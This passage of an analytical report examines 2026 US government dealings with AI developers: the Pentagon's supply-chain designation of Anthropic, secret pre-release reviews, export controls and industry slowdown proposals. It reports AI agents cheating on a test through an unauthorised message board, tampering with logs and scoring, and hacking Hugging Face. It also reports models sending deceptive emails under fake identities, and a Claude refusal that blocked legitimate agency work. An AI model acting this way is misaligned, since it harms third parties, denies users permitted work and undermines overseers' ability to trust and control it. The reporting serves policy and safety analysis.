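The strategy's most quoted line is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. If he means it in the AI researchers' sense, he is prepared to field models that sometimes act against their developers' and users' intentions. But he also uses "aligned" and "aligns" to describe plans and guidance that agree with official policy. The sentence comes between an order to measure how quickly units adopt AI and an order to track how quickly projects deploy it, so he could mean that units should not wait until their plans fit together perfectly.

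The technical meaning seems more likely, because officials rarely speak of the "risks" of poorly coordinated plans in a passage about AI. Even so, Hegseth is accepting faults in finished models that the Department buys, not deciding whether to train a system that might escape control. The line is therefore good evidence of a security agency's attitude to safety, but weak evidence of what it would do if the danger were a superintelligence. Hegseth also compares two risks without estimating either, as leaders in a race might if they had already decided.

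### Which rules remain

The board cannot waive laws passed by Congress, such as the requirement for operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production. The laws of war and the constitutional limits on searches still apply, since the contract wording covers only lawful uses.

The Department's own rules are less secure. Its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. Hegseth does not cancel or mention the directive, but he orders the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. Because the directive is not a statute, the board's power to waive requirements also seems broad enough to cover it.

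No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would permit them, subject to a policy that the Pentagon can change. A supplier that wanted a firmer limit would have to write it into the contract.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic already had such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had a special version, Claude Gov. The Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

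Anthropic restricts the commercial Claude by training it to follow certain values, running safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions because it could not see how the Department used the model.

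In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Metz writes in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company wanted assurances and the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

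Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, objected to asking Anthropic for permission. In his account, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. American officers had disliked the coded locks on nuclear weapons for a similar reason, though in 1962 the codes belonged to their own government rather than to a private company.

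The Department's distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on the later appeals ruling, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that he did not object to the use.

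### Ultimatum and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

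Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

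The formal papers followed on 3 March and were based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two did not reach an agreement.

Hegseth had used two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It filed both cases on 9 March. The company estimated that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late March, Rita Lin, a judge in California, blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court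 in Washington, declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict. The Department considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed that designation in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

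### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition. Congress wrote the law to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting military systems, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do either. Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model or shut it down once the Department has installed it. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

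Lin also thought the government's behaviour did not fit its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling its maker a threat to it. Michael was still negotiating after the designation. From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. (The export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's models in June were a separate dispute.)

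On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function.

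| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets hostile acts | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The question of a hidden switch therefore mattered little to him. The Department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one in training. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Department unsure that Claude would work when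 needed. He thought Hegseth could reasonably make a clean break rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but in their view it had not caused the exclusion. They held that because the Department needed to act quickly, it could hear the company's objections after the exclusion.

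Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

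The evidence that Claude had refused government requests is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a developer's training can get in the way of legitimate work, but not that Claude Gov had failed the military. The majority's point about future versions is stronger. Testing today's model can't guarantee how the next one will behave, although the Department can also test the next one before using it.

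Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to other kinds of threat. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains excluded from the Department's supply chain.

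### Retaliation or civilian control

Anthropic's supporters see a security agency that punished a developer for keeping safety limits. The two limits had applied since the Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and it had not treated them as a national security risk until the designation. Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked the company's politics and its "arrogance", and Hegseth went much further than cancelling a contract by trying to cut the company off from every business that works with the military. Government lawyers later retreated from that position and told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the law firm Wiley's website.

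The government's supporters view the dispute as elected leaders refusing to let a supplier decide military policy. They argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker might object to the mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical AI can also reserve control over lawful military uses. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive controlling superintelligence has some reason to agree. If AI systems become decisive in war, companies will in effect set military policy through the terms on which they supply them.

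Anthropic, Lin and the government all accept that the Department may choose another supplier, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Civilian control justifies ending the contract, but it does not explain why the Department also needed a label that it normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. Katsas answers that Claude was also inside contractors' products, so declining to buy it would not have been enough. That could justify removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it elsewhere. The Department's demand therefore looks like an assertion of civilian control, but its response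 was broad enough to look more like punishment.

Political leaders drove the decision, and much of the wider security establishment opposed it. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and a former defence secretary, Leon Panetta, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. An elected president made reluctant officers accept safety locks in 1962, but in 2026 another backed the Department against Anthropic, an outside company that wanted limits and had only a contract to rely on.

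### Other developers' terms, and what changed

Competition between developers weakened Anthropic's position. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The agreement apparently included some technical safeguards, because Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He also accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about the issue. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is poor evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

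Hegseth's January order is better evidence. It required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract by early July. A developer that complied could still train its models as it liked and add technical safeguards, but its terms could not let it veto lawful uses. The litigation does not establish whether any company negotiated an exception. Some staff at rival companies were uneasy, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

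The dispute was over how the Department could use Claude. In Lin's account of the negotiations, the Department does not demand that Anthropic change how it trains or tests its models, and there is no sign that Anthropic did so. The only relaxation she records is in the usage policy, where Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the ultimatum. The dispute clearly shows a security agency refusing limits that a developer was willing to lose money to keep, but it does not show a race making alignment work impossible. The Department's need for reliable weapons gives it a reason to want some of that work, as Amodei's argument about autonomous warfare implied.

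The appeals ruling could still affect training. Katsas relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as well as those in its contract, and held that good motives are no defence. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and by his reasoning a refusal that blocks a lawful military task could count towards a designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raises the concern that companies will be more careful about making disputes with the Department public. Several of the Cold War safety fixes came only after outsiders objected or the press found out, so future problems could be harder to correct if suppliers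 keep quiet.

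## US security officials as gatekeepers of new models, 2026

While the Pentagon pressed developers to drop limits on how it could use their models, other parts of the US government began to delay the models' release. Between June and October 2026, officials arranged for security agencies to examine new models before launch, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, asked OpenAI to hold back another, and put the director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force. Fear of a rival therefore does not always push security officials towards speed.

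### The June order

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was a breakthrough in hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government.

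The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop the test together. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of War, decides which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

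Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before release to these partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes them as coming before public release. The public may wait longer, because the order sets no limit on the partners' head start. Trump also wrote that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licensing or permit system.

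The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2024. The change was that an intelligence agency would decide which models needed special treatment.

Competition also shaped the order. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30. This two-thirds cut fits the mildest version of the claim, that a race reduces safety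 measures without eliminating them.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after the order, the government turned to export controls, a much blunter tool. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while keeping the more powerful Mythos 5 restricted. At about 5.30 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter imposing the controls on both models, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which relays Axios's reporting. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

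The government has not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House then worried that China might gain access too. One source told Axios that Fable 5 had completed the government's pre-release testing and that Anthropic had been approved to launch it. If so, the testers either missed the weakness or judged it acceptable, and other officials overruled them three days after the launch.

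Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials feared the models or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Fear seems more likely, because the government lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued, and it also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent,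 fair, clear".

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office had asked for a narrower release. OpenAI launched the model the next day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and told staff it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

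| Action | Who took it | Binding? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | NSA and other agencies | No | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Yes | 12 June to 1 July |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | No | 26 June to about 8 July |

A trade department and two White House offices, not the NSA or the military, took the two actions that delayed models in June. They acted on national security grounds, so the case is evidence more about security thinking across the government than about security agencies alone.

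### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had argued the point at length for the center in August. He accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that together the steps let the president set the standard for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and Conner regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. Axios' source described OpenAI as more willing, saying that it had been working proactively with the administration on the release.

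After the June order, the White House denied in a post that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, warned on 1 October against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

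The government is right that no statute obliges a developer to submit a model, and an analysis published by Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without such a statute. But for 18 days in June, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required". OpenAI waited for an approval that the June order did not require. Developers now know what officials can do to a company that ignores a request, so Conner's label describes their incentives well.

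Under an ordinary licensing system, developers would at least know what they had to prove, and could build the necessary safeguards before finishing a model. Developers that have to guess the standard may spend their effort on pleasing officials, or discover a problem only when the Commerce Department writes to them after launch.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. On 4 August they went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. They said they would not publish it, although they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

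Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than a single agency, review each model. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by the company's own employees.

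Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. That is odd if the worry is misuse, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The exemption also leaves out leading Chinese models, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered those. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

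Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wants rigorous testing of advanced models but does not trust this administration to choose fairly among companies in secret. In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. But the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

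Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged deliberation |
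| A May draft of the executive order, cited as covering the legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, business confidentiality |

The listed messages to companies start on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before officials finished the framework. They identify partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names. The messages fit Stratfor's description better.

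Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published the hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign agencies could learn which weaknesses American officials fear most. These reasons do not apply to the legal basis of the scheme, the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. Officials could release those and keep the test questions classified.

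Secrecy weakens outside checks. Researchers cannot say whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, because they do not know what the tests measure beyond hacking. Companies that missed the briefing may stay away from a process they know too little about, according to Semafor. Allied governments may be no better informed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. Some American warheads stayed on alert with known faults until newspapers reported the danger, and weaknesses in a classified test of AI models could stay hidden for just as long.

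### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting the previous week with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is a task force on AI policy, not the centralised project to build superintelligence that Aschenbrenner forecast. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

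The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to do its work, so it is too early to judge whether it will favour speed or caution. Its leadership, with an intelligence chief at the centre, brings AI policy closer to the arrangement the claim describes. A wide consultation would let people outside the intelligence agencies give their views, but they would not have a vote like the one Sandia's engineers had over warheads.

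Outside experts had already given the administration much advice about who should control releases. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a lighter arrangement, requiring no new law, in which developers would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute supports their idea and warns that any stronger control over releases will eventually become a political weapon.

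Safety advocates and critics of regulation both dislike the current system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, says that the rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. They agree only in opposing secrecy and arbitrary decisions, since Thierer would presumably also object to a strict public rulebook.

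### Misuse, theft and loss of control

The June delays show that officials who believe in a race can still hold a model back. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had by then caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, competitors take the least care when they are level, yet the American government became more careful. Officials may, however, not have accepted those evaluations and may have thought they had a lead to protect.

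That possibility matters because holding back a model can be a way of racing. If the fear is that Chinese or Russian military intelligence will use an American model, keeping it from foreigners protects American superiority, and the developer still has the model. Stratfor argues that the restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, and a long series of them might. But Anthropic could not offer its newest public model for only 19 days, and OpenAI waited about 12 days for a broad launch. Delays of that length reduce revenue and drive away customers more than they slow research. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether security officials would accept a safety measure that slowed the race itself.

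Export controls keep a model away from certain users but don't change how it behaves, much like the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons. A test of hacking skill is somewhat more relevant to loss of control, because an AI system would probably need to break into other computers to escape. But the test would not show whether the system had any tendency to try to escape.

The British government's AI Security Institute found signs of such a tendency in both companies' models. During cybersecurity tests in July, according to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and a GPT-5.6 model took two. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it traced all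 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. The American government had ended its restrictions on Mythos 5 before these tests began, and it approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the American government's own testers had looked for this kind of behaviour. Other researchers could use the British findings because the institute published them.

Checking for loss of control just before release is also late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. Nolan relays two OpenAI researchers' account of how the company's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early May, agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and over time they used it to share partly working attacks and divide up the work. A review in the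 last 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent this.

Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers automate much of their work with Fable and Mythos, including work that Fable's safeguards prevent outsiders from doing. Limits on public access don't affect that work. The framework does restrict employees' access during the review, but officials have asked companies to submit models only when they are nearly ready for release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* calls this combination bizarre. A company would lose full use of its best research tool for up to a month, so it has a reason to delay the review and keep the model to itself for longer. The June order doesn't limit how fast a company may train a new model, and in the autumn the developers tried to settle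 that question among themselves.

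## The developers' attempt to slow down together, September to November 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei over the limits on Claude, but it gave other developers as the reason, not the Pentagon. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together.

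### If a rival cuts corners

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, explains why the company changed its mind. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the measures moved to the recommendations include security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had.

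Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
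| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise |

The first row is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the front-runner uses its lead for safety and stops doing so when the lead is gone. The last row is the dangerous case in that model, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it went ahead mainly because other companies' models were already creating similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, would have to approve the risk report.

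OpenAI's older clause works differently. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May, and the company began rewriting it in August. Google DeepMind's policy contained a similar allowance when Brundage compared the three companies in 2025.

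A careless rival could lead OpenAI to relax a safeguard under its clause, and could keep Anthropic from adopting a stronger one under its policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

The case for conditional promises is better than these critics allow. A company in a trust dilemma would want to restrain itself if it knew the others were doing so, and would promise to do so on that condition. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma that intended to race whatever happened would make the same promise, because it wouldn't have to act on it until the others held back. Outside checks would be the only way to distinguish between the two.

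### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's computers when they were supposed to be taking a test. Two outside organisations investigated: METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

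Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, grew out of this effort. OpenAI did not know it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

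Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she says relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to train models with no inclination to cheat, under rules that apply to everyone.

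This was a small-scale loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions for days, although nothing suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped them once it noticed. They also seem to have wanted a high score rather than power or freedom. That is only partly reassuring, since pursuing a score was enough to make them attack another company.

OpenAI asked the three outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although its staff had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

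### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI slowed down before anyone proposed a joint slowdown. After the attack, it stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed that work. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company gave no start date. Many other experiments with Astra were waiting for more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue.

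Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If a serious alert cannot be ruled out as a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20 units of computing power for every 100 used by the models they monitor. If computing power were the only limit, work that used to take five months would take six. Few developers have given such a clear figure for the burden of a safety measure, and OpenAI accepted that burden without any promise from a rival.

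The pauses are evidence against the claim that a race makes safety measures impossible. But they came after an accident, much as NASA stopped flying after Apollo 1. The new security also protects OpenAI from an attack by its own models, so the company would have had good reason to pay for much of it out of self-interest alone. OpenAI also kept racing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for similar models being built elsewhere. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

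### Amodei's plan

Amodei published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He thinks recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

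His second reason is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over "the entire internet" through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not explain how he arrived at these figures. He acknowledges that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, and says every leading developer should act as if the attack had been its own failure.

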